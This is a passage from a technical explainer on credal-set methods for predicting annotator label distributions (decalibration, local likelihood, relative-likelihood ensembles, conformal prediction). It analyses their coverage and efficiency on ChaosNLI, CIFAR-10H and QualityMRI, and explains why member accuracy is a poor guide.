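These examples also show the main weakness of decalibration. The width of an interval depends only on the predicted probability and on shifts that are the same for all items. If a network predicts an even split for a familiar item and for one unlike anything in its training data, both get the same credal set, even though the purpose of predicting a set is to tell such cases apart. Overconfident predictions are also a problem, because a label with a predicted probability of 0.001 cannot rise above 0.002 in this example, even if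 20 percent of annotators chose it.

The allowed shift depends on how closely the network fits its training labels. Each item adds roughly ½t²·pₖ(1 − pₖ) to the drop in log-likelihood caused by a small shift t, and this amount is largest when the network is unsure about label k. With 2,000 training items on which pₖ(1 − pₖ) averages 0.15, the allowed shift at α = 0.8 is only about 0.04 in either direction, so a prediction of 0.60 becomes the interval 0.59 to 0.61. If the network has instead almost memorised the labels, giving each a probability of 0.999, and the three labels are equally common, the allowed shift is about 0.57 and the same prediction becomes 0.46 to 0.73. Wider sets may well suit an overfitted network, but the extra width is due to the network's fit rather than to the item.

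Hofman and colleagues also analyse a more general version that shifts all the logits together. The upper ends of the intervals are still easy to find, because each is the solution of a convex optimisation problem, where a search cannot get stuck at a merely local maximum. The lower ends are harder to find because the search can have several local minima. Their experiments therefore use single-label shifts, which can miss some distributions that combined shifts would reach, so the intervals may be too narrow.

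Decalibration needs only a model's logits on labelled data, so it works with models that few users could retrain. Hofman and colleagues applied it to TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, and to CLIP, which matches images with text. *probly*, a Python library for uncertainty estimation available on PyPI, includes both decalibration and relative-likelihood ensembles. According to its changelog, replacing a general-purpose optimiser with bisection cut the time needed to find the shifts from days to minutes.

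### Weighing nearby training items

A method must account for how much of the training data resembles an item if it is to give unfamiliar items wider sets than familiar ones. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, published in October, build this into the likelihood. They developed the method for decisions in which a rare bad outcome matters more than the average outcome, such as choosing a medical treatment, where underestimating a small probability can be harmful.

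The method uses a trained network only for its embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes for each item just before the last layer. Each training item gets a weight between 0 and 1 according to how close its embedding is to the new item's. The evidence eₖ for label k is the sum of the weights of the training items with that label, and the total evidence e is the sum of eₖ over all labels. The local estimate of label k's probability is p̂ₖ = eₖ/e. If ten training items are nearly identical to the new one and six of them have the label neutral, the total evidence is about 10 and the estimate for neutral is 0.6.

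The method then treats the weighted labels like coin tosses. The relative likelihood of a candidate distribution p is

Π (pₖ / p̂ₖ)^eₖ

Its logarithm equals −e·KL(p̂‖p), with the divergence in nats. Requiring a relative likelihood of at least α is therefore the same as requiring

KL(p̂‖p) ≤ log(1/α) / e

The plausible distributions form a divergence ball, a region around the local estimate whose radius shrinks as the evidence grows. The lowest and highest probabilities of each label within the ball are the endpoints of its usual interval. The table shows these intervals for a label with an estimated probability of 0.6 at α = 0.2.

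| Total evidence | Radius (nats) | Interval for the label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.32 to 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.51 to 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.0016 | 0.57 to 0.63 |

The row for 10 matches the coin after ten tosses. With an evidence of 2, the interval rules out very little, and as the evidence approaches zero, the set grows to cover the whole triangle. So two items with the same estimate can get very different sets, which is not possible with decalibration.

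Rare labels can also receive more probability. If none of the nearby items has a certain label, its estimated probability is zero, but its upper bound is 1 − α^(1/e), where e is the evidence. At α = 0.2, this bound is 0.55 for e = 2, 0.15 for e = 10 and 0.016 for e = 100. This suits annotator distributions, because a few people often choose a label that would seldom appear in a training set with one vote per item.

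The total evidence depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance. If they fall slowly, more items contribute, and the sets become smaller even though the additional items are less similar. Together, α and this rate therefore determine the size of the sets.

The formula accounts for having too few neighbours, but it assumes that the neighbours have the same label distribution as the new item. For example, a network might place the "Nothing changed" item near 100 others whose hypotheses directly contradict something in the premise, 80 of them labelled contradiction. At α = 0.2, the interval for contradiction would then be 0.72 to 0.86, although only 20 percent of the item's annotators chose that label. Counting votes from the same neighbour separately can also make the set too narrow. If a single neighbour came with 100 votes, the evidence would be about 100, but it would all come from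 one item, which may have divided people differently from the new one.

In the October paper, Löhr and colleagues name the reliance on good embeddings as a limitation. They leave open whether their credal sets can come with a formal guarantee, as conformal prediction sets do.

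## Measuring the coverage and efficiency of credal sets

The plausibility threshold α controls the size of a credal set, but we can't tell from α how often the sets will contain the annotators' distribution. We can count how often they do on a dataset such as ChaosNLI. Löhr and colleagues did this for five credal methods, in the first systematic comparison of its kind. They adapted their two measures, coverage and efficiency, from conformal prediction, a family of methods that output sets with a guaranteed error rate.

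Coverage is the share of test items whose annotator distribution lies inside the predicted set. For N items with annotator distributions pᵢ and predicted sets Qᵢ, it is

coverage = (1/N) Σ [pᵢ ∈ Qᵢ]

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Efficiency is one minus the average width of the probability intervals:

efficiency = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ (1/K) Σₖ (upperᵢₖ − lowerᵢₖ)

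The bounds are the highest and lowest probabilities that any distribution in the set for item i gives to label k. In the earlier example with three members, the average width is 0.23, so the efficiency is 0.77.

Efficiency should be calculated from bounds that some distribution in the set reaches. Suppose a network outputs probability intervals of 0.5 to 0.9, 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.3 for three labels. The first label's probability cannot exceed 0.6, because the other two probabilities add up to at least 0.4. Lowering its upper bound to 0.6 raises the efficiency from 0.80 to 0.90. Intervals that come directly from ensemble members' predictions don't need this correction.

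Löhr and colleagues chose average width over volume because volume is hard to compute and interpret when there are many labels. They use efficiency only to describe the size of a set, and they measure epistemic uncertainty separately.

Checking containment is simple for interval sets. Each label's share of the votes must lie between its two bounds, and a single label outside its interval makes the whole item a miss. For a convex hull, the check is a linear program, which searches for weights w₁ to w_M that are at least zero, add up to 1, and satisfy

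Σ wₘ pₘₖ = pₖ for every label k

where pₘₖ is the probability that member m gives to label k. If such weights exist, the distribution is inside. For the "Nothing changed" item and the two predictions (0.02, 0.90, 0.08) and (0.07, 0.55, 0.38), the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. probly's *Convex credal set*, a page of the library's documentation, defines membership in the same way.

### Why the two measures belong together

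Either measure alone is easy to maximise. Predicting the whole triangle for every item gives a coverage of 1 but an efficiency of 0. Predicting a single point gives an efficiency of 1, but the coverage is practically 0 because the point would have to match the vote shares exactly.

Löhr and colleagues therefore call one method better than another only if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on at least one, a relation known as Pareto dominance. For example, a method with a coverage of 0.6 and an efficiency of 0.5 dominates one with a coverage of 0.5 and an efficiency of 0.4. If the second method instead had a coverage of 0.8 and an efficiency of 0.3, neither would dominate the other, and the choice would depend on how serious a miss is. The results that no other result dominates form the Pareto front.

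Random guessing provides a minimum standard. Suppose a program ignores the item, predicts the whole triangle with probability r, and otherwise predicts an arbitrary point. Its coverage is r and its efficiency is 1 − r, so the two add up to 1. If a method's coverage and efficiency add up to less than 1, this program can beat it on both measures with a suitable choice of r.

### The comparison on ChaosNLI

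For ChaosNLI, Löhr and colleagues trained small four-layer networks on 768-dimensional embeddings of premise-hypothesis pairs. Each method had 20 members, trained on labels sampled from the annotators' votes. The results are averages over three runs, and the last column of the table adds the two scores.

| Method | Coverage | Efficiency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.2 | 0.851 | 0.312 | 1.16 |
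| Relative likelihood, α = 0.6 | 0.559 | 0.488 | 1.05 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 1.0 | 0.246 | 0.757 | 1.00 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.453 | 0.607 | 1.06 |
| Credal Bayesian networks | 0.195 | 0.648 | 0.84 |
| Credal deep ensembles | 0.001 | 0.978 | 0.98 |

Lowering α raised coverage and reduced efficiency, as intended. At α = 1.0, where the sets should be single points, the members' predictions still differed, and the intervals had an average width of 0.24.

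The relative-likelihood ensemble was the only method to reach high coverage on ChaosNLI, but its sets were very wide. At α = 0.2, the average interval was 0.69 wide, for example from 0.10 to 0.79, which barely narrows down how the annotators split. Löhr and colleagues argue that the low-coverage end matters less, since few users would want a coverage of 0.3. That is reasonable, but on this dataset the sets are not both reliable and informative at either end of the range.

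At α = 1.0, the relative-likelihood ensemble dominates the credal Bayesian networks, but it does not dominate the wrapper at any threshold. At α = 0.8, its coverage was 0.410 and its efficiency 0.631, and a straight line from this result to the one at α = 0.6 passes close to the wrapper's result. The main advantage of relative likelihood on ChaosNLI is therefore that users can adjust it. Widening all of the wrapper's intervals by a fixed margin would be a simpler way to get an adjustable method, but the study did not try this.

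Most of the sums are close to 1, so these methods did little better than the random program, and two did worse. Löhr and colleagues had to write their own version of the credal Bayesian networks from a high-level description, and some of its members seem to have learned only to predict the most common label, so a better version may score higher. Credal ensembling, which builds hulls from an ordinary ensemble, reached a coverage of at most 0.298.

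The wrapper's sets are too narrow. They missed 55 percent of the items, but would have missed at most 29 percent if the annotators' distribution differed from the members' predictions only as much as those predictions differ from one another. In that case, the annotators' share for any one label would be the lowest or highest of 21 comparable values 2 times in 21, or 9.5 percent of the time, and adding the rates for the three labels gives the 29 percent limit. The members' predictions are therefore too close together, or they share errors that their spread does not reflect.

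### Comparing results across datasets

The same study covered two image datasets, again with 20 members per method.

| Method | CIFAR-10: coverage | CIFAR-10: efficiency | QualityMRI: coverage | QualityMRI: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.2 | 0.754 | 0.766 | 0.796 | 0.261 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.950 | 0.500 | 0.526 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.450 | 0.963 | 0.355 | 0.608 |
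| Credal Bayesian networks | 0.331 | 0.871 | 0.780 | 0.184 |
| Credal deep ensembles | 0.094 | 0.999 | 0.188 | 0.792 |

The same threshold gives different coverage on each dataset. At α = 0.2, coverage was 0.851 on ChaosNLI, 0.754 on CIFAR-10 and 0.796 on QualityMRI. A user who needs a particular coverage has to choose α separately for each dataset, or add a conformal step that guarantees it.

All methods had their highest efficiency on CIFAR-10. Löhr and colleagues expect coverage and efficiency to improve with the quality of the best model, which is very accurate on that dataset. But the number of labels also affects efficiency. Suppose a credal set allows any split of probability between cat and dog and gives every other label a probability of 0. With ten labels, two intervals have a width of 1 and eight have a width of 0, so the efficiency is 0.80. With three labels, it would be 0.33.

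High agreement among annotators also makes CIFAR-10 easy to cover. A single network could give its top label the interval 0.8 to 1 and every other label 0 to 0.2, for an efficiency of 0.80. On average, only 5 percent of an image's votes go to labels other than the majority label, so at most a quarter of the images can have more than 20 percent of their votes there. If the network picks the majority label about 94 percent of the time, this rule has a coverage of at least about 0.68, and probably more. The relative-likelihood ensemble had a coverage of 0.680 and an efficiency of 0.824. Future comparisons should include this kind of baseline, because the random program is too weak a standard when annotators agree almost unanimously on most items.

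The results for QualityMRI are much less certain. The reported values are consistent with a test set of only 62 images, which would give a coverage near 0.5 a standard error of about 0.06. For the Bayesian networks, coverage had a standard deviation of 0.31 between runs.

### The number of members and the starting bias

Löhr and colleagues repeated the ChaosNLI experiment with 1 to 50 members. The Pareto front expanded as they added members, up to about 20, and hardly changed after that. With two or three members, even α = 0 did not produce the whole triangle. Reaching all three corners takes three biased members, and one member is probably the best network itself, so at least four are necessary. By the same reasoning, the ten labels in CIFAR-10 require at least 11 members, so 20 may be too few for that dataset, which this experiment did not cover.

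They also varied the starting bias from 5 to 500. A larger bias raised coverage, so the size of the sets depends on the bias as well as the threshold α. With a bias of 200 or more, even high values of α did not give small sets. At 500, where some members seem to have missed their targets, the effect of α partly reversed, and high values led to higher coverage and lower efficiency than low ones.

Decalibration, which shifts the logits of one trained network, rules out such reversals. For a given network, the set at a higher α always lies inside the set at a lower α, so raising α never increases coverage or reduces efficiency. Hofman and colleagues evaluated the method on the same three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it dominated the relative-likelihood ensembles at high coverage and performed about as well at medium coverage. It also dominated the wrapper, the credal Bayesian networks and the credal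 deep ensembles. On QualityMRI it dominated the relative-likelihood ensembles.

On ChaosNLI, decalibration was about as good as the relative-likelihood ensembles at high coverage and as credal ensembling at low coverage. A single network thus reached almost the whole range that had required two kinds of ensemble in the earlier study. This is surprising, because decalibration gives the same set to any two items with the same prediction, even if one is much less familiar than the other. Recognising unfamiliar items may bring little benefit on these test sets, which resemble the training data. Good coverage and efficiency here are therefore weak evidence that a method gives wider sets to less familiar items.

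Hofman and colleagues also applied decalibration to CLIP and two related models, SigLIP and SigLIP-2, which classified CIFAR-10 images without training on that task. All three achieved both high coverage and high efficiency. The procedure still required labelled CIFAR-10 training images to find the allowed shifts.

In their October 2026 paper, Löhr and colleagues tested the local-likelihood method, which weighs nearby training items, on CIFAR-10H. It was competitive with the other methods and combined high coverage with good efficiency. They did not test it on ChaosNLI, whose SNLI and MNLI parts have only 3,113 items in total, compared with the 45,000 training images the method could search for neighbours on CIFAR-10. With fewer close neighbours, its sets would be wider.

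### How a limited number of votes distorts coverage

All these tests treat the observed vote shares as the true distribution. Suppose the true share for a label is 0.58 and the predicted interval is 0.40 to 0.60. The interval contains the true share, but with 100 votes the observed share is above 0.60 about 31 percent of the time, and the test then records a miss. Conversely, if the true share is 0.62, the interval misses it, but the observed share is 0.60 or less about 38 percent of the time, and the test then usually records a success.

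The two errors do not cancel when the sets are good. In the next table, each of the two labels has a true share of 0.5 and every interval contains that value, so coverage should be 100 percent in every row.

| Predicted interval | Measured coverage with 50 votes | Measured coverage with 100 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 11% | 24% |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 52% | 73% |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 88% | 96% |

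The more precise a correct set is, the more often the test rejects it. A method that always predicted the true distribution exactly would have a measured coverage close to zero. This limits how high any method's measured coverage and efficiency can be together, and the limit depends on the number of votes.

On ChaosNLI, the sets are too wide for sampling error in the votes to explain most of the misses. At α = 1.0, the average interval had a width of 0.24. If every interval had this width and were centred on the true share, the sets would contain the 100-vote distribution for more than 95 percent of the items, but they contained it for only 25 percent. On CIFAR-10, sampling error could distort the measured coverage substantially. The wrapper's intervals there had an average width of only 0.037, while a share of 95 percent estimated from 51 votes has a standard error of 0.03.

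More labels also make the test stricter. If each interval contained its label's share 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all the intervals would do so for 86 percent of items with three labels and 60 percent of items with ten.

### Labels that nobody chose

In CIFAR-10H, an average of two or three votes per image go to the nine labels other than the majority label, so almost every image has several labels with a share of exactly zero. A softmax function never outputs exactly zero, so an interval from 0.000001 to 0.02 excludes the observed share of zero by a negligible amount. A convex hull of softmax outputs also excludes zero, because any weighted average of positive numbers is positive. The prediction may even be right, since a label that 1 percent of the population would choose has a 60 percent chance of getting no votes from 51 people.

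This probably explains why credal ensembling had a coverage of 0.000 on CIFAR-10 at every setting. With no members discarded, its sets had the same efficiency as the wrapper's, 0.963, but the wrapper's coverage was 0.450. The check for intervals almost certainly allowed for some rounding, or the wrapper would have failed on nearly every image too, whereas the linear program requires the weighted averages to equal the vote shares almost exactly.

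If 20 independent predictions were scattered symmetrically around the annotators' distribution in nine dimensions, their hull would contain that distribution about 68 percent of the time, by Wendel's theorem. The shape of a hull alone would therefore not cause it to miss the distribution every time.

Löhr and colleagues also describe the sets of the credal Bayesian networks as hulls, but the coverage of these sets on CIFAR-10 was 0.331, which doesn't fit this explanation. Either the evaluation used intervals for these networks, or the zero coverage of credal ensembling has another cause. Until this is clear, the zero coverage should not count as evidence against hulls.

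The local-likelihood method largely avoids the problem. If none of the 200 nearest training items has a given label, the lower bound for that label is exactly zero, so the interval contains a share of zero without rounding. This gives the method an advantage on CIFAR-10H that has little to do with how well it represents ignorance. Comparisons would be fairer if every method used the same rounding rule. One possible rule, which none of these papers proposes, is to treat any lower bound below half a vote (about 0.01 with 51 votes) as zero.

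### Possible refinements

Coverage also doesn't measure how far a distribution lies outside the credal set. In the three-member example, the class probability intervals were 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.3. The distribution (0.61, 0.25, 0.14) is just outside the set and (0.04, 0.76, 0.20) is far outside it, but each counts as one miss.

A possible remedy is to report the total variation distance from the annotators' distribution to the nearest distribution in the set. For interval sets with reachable bounds, this distance is the larger of two sums:

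Σ max(0, pₖ − upperₖ) and Σ max(0, lowerₖ − pₖ)

The first adds up how far shares lie above their intervals, and the second adds up how far they lie below. The distances in the example are 0.01 and 0.36, so 1 in 100 annotators would have to change their vote in the first case and 36 in 100 in the second. For a hull, a linear program can find the distance. The distance to the whole triangle is always zero, so this measure would still have to be reported together with efficiency.

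The test could allow for sampling error by recording a miss only if the observed votes were improbable under every distribution in the set. Suppose there are two labels and the upper bound for one of them is 0.60. If its true share were 0.60, it would receive at least 61 of 100 votes 46 percent of the time, so 61 votes are no reason to reject the set. It would receive at least 75 votes only about 0.1 percent of the time. With a cut-off of 5 percent, misses would begin at 69 votes. With only five votes, even a unanimous vote for that label would not count as a miss, because its probability would be about 8 percent (0.6⁵). Coverage measured this way can therefore be interpreted only alongside the number of votes per item.

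Reporting coverage separately for items with low and high entropy would also help. A method can reach a coverage of 0.75 on CIFAR-10 by covering the many images on which people agree and missing most of the contested ones, even though those are the reason for predicting a set.

Another approach avoids the limits of votes by using data whose true label distributions are known. Hofman and colleagues trained a random forest on each of several tabular datasets and treated its predictions as the truth. They limited its trees to a depth of five to keep these predictions from being too extreme. They sampled one label per item from the forest's predictions, gave the labelled items to TabPFN and applied decalibration. The resulting credal sets were small and often contained the forest's distribution. This test has no sampling error in the reference distributions, but a shallow forest's predictions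 may be much easier to learn than how people disagree.

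## Why the accuracy of individual members is a poor guide

Accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, is the share of test items for which the network's most probable label is the correct one. Löhr and colleagues list the accuracy of all 20 members for each method they compared, and these accuracies are only loosely related to the coverage and efficiency of the credal sets the members produce.

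### Accuracy depends only on the top label

Suppose the annotators split (0.51, 0.48, 0.01) over entailment, neutral and contradiction. The prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) counts as correct because it gives the highest probability to entailment, the annotators' most common label, although its total variation distance from their split is 0.47. The prediction (0.48, 0.51, 0.01) is only 0.03 away but counts as wrong because it gives the highest probability to neutral.

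Members that are narrowly wrong in this way can still form a good credal set. If ten members predict (0.52, 0.47, 0.01) and ten predict (0.46, 0.53, 0.01), half of them are wrong. But the intervals are 0.46 to 0.52 for entailment, 0.47 to 0.53 for neutral and exactly 0.01 for contradiction. They contain the annotators' distribution, and the efficiency for this item is 0.96. If all 20 members instead predict (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), every member is correct, but the set does not contain the annotators' distribution.

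Accuracy also stays the same when a member's probabilities change but the ranking of the labels doesn't. For example, two members might predict (0.001, 0.950, 0.049) and (0.005, 0.900, 0.095) for the "Nothing changed" item, where the annotators' distribution is (0.04, 0.76, 0.20). Both are correct, but both give contradiction less than half of the annotators' 0.20, so the intervals between their predictions don't contain the annotators' distribution. Taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives (0.026, 0.794, 0.180) and (0.053, 0.715, 0.232), and the new intervals do contain it. Applying this change to every item could change coverage a great deal without changing accuracy.

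Nie and colleagues likewise found no apparent correlation between the accuracy of nine real language models and their distance from the annotators. DistilBERT, a compressed model, had the lowest accuracy on both the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI (70 and 51 percent) but also the lowest KL divergence (0.47 and 0.67 nats). RoBERTa-large had the highest accuracy (79 and 64 percent), but its divergences were higher, at 0.49 and 0.87 nats.

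The correlations calculated from their results are more mixed. A negative value in the table means that more accurate models were closer to the annotators.

| Part of ChaosNLI | Accuracy and Jensen–Shannon distance | Accuracy and KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −0.81 | 0.39 |
| MNLI | −0.04 | 0.83 |

On the SNLI part, the more accurate models were closer by one measure and somewhat farther by the other. On the MNLI part, they had clearly higher KL divergences, probably because they were more confident and this measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. Nine models are too few for firm estimates, and DistilBERT strongly affects the results. Still, accuracy could substitute for distance only if the correlation between them had the same sign whichever measure was used.

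### Accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions

The next table gives the range of the members' accuracies on ChaosNLI, from the least to the most accurate member, and the coverage and efficiency of their credal sets. The members of credal deep ensembles predict intervals, so Löhr and colleagues reduced each prediction to a single distribution before computing accuracy.

| Method | Range of member accuracy | Average | Coverage | Efficiency |
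|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood, α = 1.0 | 0.657 to 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.246 | 0.757 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.8 | 0.608 to 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.410 | 0.631 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.6 | 0.483 to 0.679 | 0.615 | 0.559 | 0.488 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.4 | 0.407 to 0.678 | 0.574 | 0.707 | 0.358 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.2 | 0.453 to 0.689 | 0.573 | 0.851 | 0.312 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.584 to 0.667 | 0.647 | 0.453 | 0.607 |
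| Credal Bayesian networks | 0.453 to 0.664 | 0.547 | 0.195 | 0.648 |
| Credal deep ensembles | 0.446 to 0.560 | 0.504 | 0.001 | 0.978 |

Lowering α from 1.0 to 0.2, which stops some members earlier, reduced the members' average accuracy by ten points but more than tripled coverage. Choosing the ensemble with the most accurate members would therefore mean choosing the one that misses three quarters of the items. That ensemble might still suit someone who wants small sets, because efficiency fell as coverage rose.

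Accuracy does not determine coverage even within this one method. The ensembles at α = 0.4 and α = 0.2 have almost the same average accuracy, but their coverage differs by 14 points.

The CIFAR-10 results are an even clearer example. The members of the wrapper and the credal deep ensembles all had accuracies between 0.941 and 0.945, but coverage was 0.450 for the wrapper and 0.094 for the credal deep ensembles. The relative-likelihood ensemble at α = 1.0 had slightly less accurate members, between 0.933 and 0.943, but the highest coverage of the three, 0.498.

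Coverage depends on whether the members err in different directions, so inaccurate members alone do not produce high coverage. On ChaosNLI, the credal Bayesian networks and the credal deep ensembles had less accurate members than the relative-likelihood ensemble at α = 0.2, but they covered far fewer items. For example, twenty networks that ignore the text and always predict the overall label frequencies would all be inaccurate, but their predictions would be identical, so the credal set would be a single point.

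The starting bias pushes the relative-likelihood members toward different labels, and its effect is still visible in their accuracies at α = 0.2. The six members that started out certain of the least common label had an average accuracy of 0.531, compared with 0.585 for the 13 that started from the other two labels. The six probably still gave their assigned label too much probability when training stopped, which made them wrong more often but also widened the sets.

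### The same networks can give different coverage

The coverage of a fixed group of networks depends on how a method turns their predictions into a set. On ChaosNLI, the wrapper's intervals had a coverage of 0.453. Credal ensembling, which takes the convex hull instead, covered 0.298 with no members dropped. Both had an efficiency of 0.607. Löhr and colleagues attribute the difference in coverage to how the two sets are constructed. For the same predictions, a hull can never cover more items than the intervals.

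The accuracies listed for credal ensembling probably don't describe individual networks. The method sorts the members' predictions for each item by how close they are to the centre, and the accuracies mostly fall from the top of the list to the bottom. The first entry therefore seems to be the accuracy of whichever prediction was closest to the centre for each item, and the last that of whichever was farthest away. This could explain why the last entry is only 0.480, while the wrapper's least accurate member scored 0.584, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the two methods used different networks. It could also explain why the first entry on CIFAR-10, 0.955, is higher than the accuracy of any network in the wrapper's list, since predictions close to an ensemble's average could be more accurate than any single member.

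Sorting moves correct predictions from one entry to another but does not change their total number, so the two lists should have the same average if the two methods shared their networks. The averages match on both ChaosNLI (0.647) and CIFAR-10 (0.943). The efficiencies and their standard deviations between runs also match to three decimals, so the two methods almost certainly used the same networks on these datasets. On QualityMRI, the averages are 0.418 and 0.421 and the efficiencies are 0.608 and 0.611, so the networks probably differed.

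If this reading is right, the list also shows the effect of removing the least accurate predictions. Dropping the farthest 20 percent of predictions on ChaosNLI raises the average accuracy of the rest from 0.647 to 0.665. Coverage falls from 0.298 to 0.165, and efficiency rises from 0.607 to 0.769. The farthest prediction was still correct on 48 percent of the items, so outliers are not always mistakes.

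### Perfect coverage from members that learned nothing

At α = 0, the relative-likelihood ensemble covered every item in ChaosNLI. One member was the best network, with an accuracy of 0.678. The other 19 had accuracies of 0.370, 0.453 and 0.178, repeating in that order.

These three numbers add up to 1, apart from rounding (1.001), as we would expect if each member always predicted one label. Such a member is correct on exactly the items that have its label, and every item has one of the three labels. The same explanation fits the accuracies on the other datasets, QualityMRI (0.624 and 0.376) and CIFAR-10 (close to 0.10 for each of the ten labels).

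The members had evidently kept their starting bias and learned nothing from the data. Together they span the whole probability triangle, so their perfect coverage is uninformative. The accuracies also show that this ensemble did not follow the published algorithm, which would have trained most members at least partly and brought the last ones close to the best network.

Such an ensemble is a useful check, though nobody would use it to make predictions. Hofman and colleagues include α = 0 in their experiments to verify that decalibration can produce sufficiently diverse sets. If a method can't fill the triangle when every model counts as plausible, it probably won't reach the edges of the plausible range at higher thresholds either.

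### Disagreement limits how accurate a network can be

Suppose the correct label for a test item is the vote of one randomly drawn annotator. A network that predicts label k is then correct with probability pₖ, the share of annotators who choose k. Its best option is the majority label, so its expected accuracy on the item cannot exceed

max pₖ

The premise of one MNLI item describes some men going out for a drink and a woman at the bar with a fabulous face and figure. The hypothesis is that the men did not appreciate her figure. Nie and colleagues collected 56 votes for contradiction and 44 for neutral, so a network's accuracy against these votes is at most 56 percent. A network that predicts exactly this split reaches that limit, and so does one that is certain of contradiction, because both rank contradiction first.

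The limit for a whole dataset is the average of its items' largest shares. For CIFAR-10H, this is 95 percent. For ChaosNLI, the average entropy of 0.932 bits gives an upper bound. At a given entropy, the largest share is highest when the other two labels divide the rest evenly, and with (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) the entropy is already 0.92 bits. No classifier could therefore agree with a randomly drawn annotator on more than about 80 percent of the items. (This is a case of Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess an uncertain outcome.)

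If the majority label counts as correct, a network could in principle score 100 percent, but close votes make that label unreliable. If 56 percent of the population would choose contradiction for the item above, about one in ten panels of 100 annotators would still give neutral more votes. The mismatch between votes and majority labels also causes problems for calibration measures.

Nie and colleagues measured this effect by having 100 new annotators label 200 items from each part of ChaosNLI. The new majority matched the first 100-vote majority on 94 percent of the SNLI items and 86 percent of the MNLI items. It matched the older five-vote labels on only 77.5 percent of the SNLI items and 66 percent of the MNLI items.

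On the MNLI part, RoBERTa-large matched the older labels 67 percent of the time, about as often as the new panel of 100 people did. Judged by accuracy alone, the model would look as good as the panel. But its KL divergence from the annotators' label distribution was 0.87 nats, compared with 0.04 for the panel.

Changing the reference labels can also change accuracy, even when the predictions stay the same. When Nie and colleagues replaced the five-vote majority with the 100-vote majority, all nine models gained between 1 and 7 points of accuracy on the SNLI part and lost between 4 and 7 on the MNLI part. The changes would probably be smaller on NLI items not selected for disagreement.

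Most of the models' errors come from contested items. Nie and colleagues divided the SNLI and MNLI items into five groups by entropy, and accuracy fell from about 90 percent in the group with the most agreement to about 50 percent in the group with the least. A difference of a few points in accuracy between two members may therefore come mainly from items where the annotators hardly favoured one label. The probabilities of the other labels also matter most on these items.

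### What member accuracy is useful for

Accuracy is a quick way to find members that failed to train. Among the credal Bayesian networks on ChaosNLI, four members had an average accuracy of 0.453 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.010. The members at α = 0 that always predict the most common label have exactly the same figures, so the four Bayesian members almost certainly predicted only that label in every run. Several others averaged around 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.08, which is consistent with failure in two of the three runs.

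The same check casts doubt on the whole comparison for QualityMRI, where always predicting the more common label gives an accuracy of 0.624. The wrapper's members scored between 0.392 and 0.457, worse than tossing a coin. In the relative-likelihood ensemble, the network that stands in for the best model scored 0.602 for most values of α, and only four of the 20 members at α = 0.2 scored above 0.624. With so few test images, small differences may be due to chance, but the accuracies provide little evidence that the networks learned to recognise image quality. The coverage of 0.796 at α = 0.2 may therefore be due almost entirely to wide intervals.

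The right baseline for a member's accuracy is that of always predicting the most common label. On ChaosNLI, a network can reach 0.45 this way without reading the text, while random guessing would be expected to reach only one third. In a relative-likelihood ensemble, a member below this baseline has not necessarily failed, because the method deliberately stops some members early. The best network's accuracy is more important to check there, since every other member's target depends on that network.

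Accuracy also limits how often two members can choose different top labels. If both have accuracy a, at least one of them is wrong wherever they differ, so they can differ on at most a share 2(1 − a) of the items. Two CIFAR-10 networks with an accuracy of 0.943 can differ on no more than 11.4 percent of the images. For two networks with an accuracy of 0.60, the limit is 80 percent, but they may agree on every item. A table of accuracies doesn't show how often the members actually differ. Reporting how often pairs of members choose different labels fills that gap, although two members with the same top label can still give it very different probabilities.

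When users need a single answer as well as a credal set, the accuracy of the averaged prediction matters too, but it can't be inferred from the accuracy of the individual members. On CIFAR-10, the predictions closest to the centre of the ordinary ensemble appear to have been more accurate than any one of its networks. On ChaosNLI, the averaged prediction of the ensemble at α = 0 would have an accuracy of only 0.370, compared with 0.678 for its best network. Seven of the 20 members always predict one label, six always predict the second and six the third. The remaining network is the best one, but its weight is only 5 percent, so it could never overturn the first label's lead. The averaged prediction would therefore choose that label for practically every item.

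Löhr and colleagues state that their method improves the representation of uncertainty without compromising predictive performance. This is easy to achieve if the single prediction comes from the best network, which is already a member, and the credal set comes from the whole ensemble. If the single prediction is instead the average of all members at a low α, the claim would need a separate test, because the average gives members stopped early as much weight as the best one.

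## Setting credal sets to a guaranteed coverage

With a relative-likelihood ensemble, the user chooses the plausibility threshold and then has to measure the coverage. With conformal prediction, the user first chooses the miscoverage level δ, the share of items whose sets may fail to contain the annotator distribution. The user then calculates how large the sets must be from a sample of items with known annotator distributions.

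### Split conformal prediction for distributions

The method splits the annotated items into a training set and a calibration set. The network learns only from the training set, so the calibration set shows how far its predictions tend to be from the annotators on new items. The steps are:

1. For each of the n calibration items, compute a score for how badly the prediction fits, such as the total variation distance between the predicted and the annotator distribution.
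2. Sort the scores and pick the kth smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
3. For a new item, output every distribution whose distance from the prediction is no larger than that score.

With 99 calibration items and δ = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.25, and the network predicts (0.10, 0.60, 0.30) for the "Nothing changed" item. The credal set then contains every distribution within 0.25 of the prediction, so the probability can range from 0 to 0.35 for entailment, 0.35 to 0.85 for neutral and 0.05 to 0.55 for contradiction. The annotators' distribution, (0.04, 0.76, 0.20), is 0.16 from the prediction, so it is in the set.

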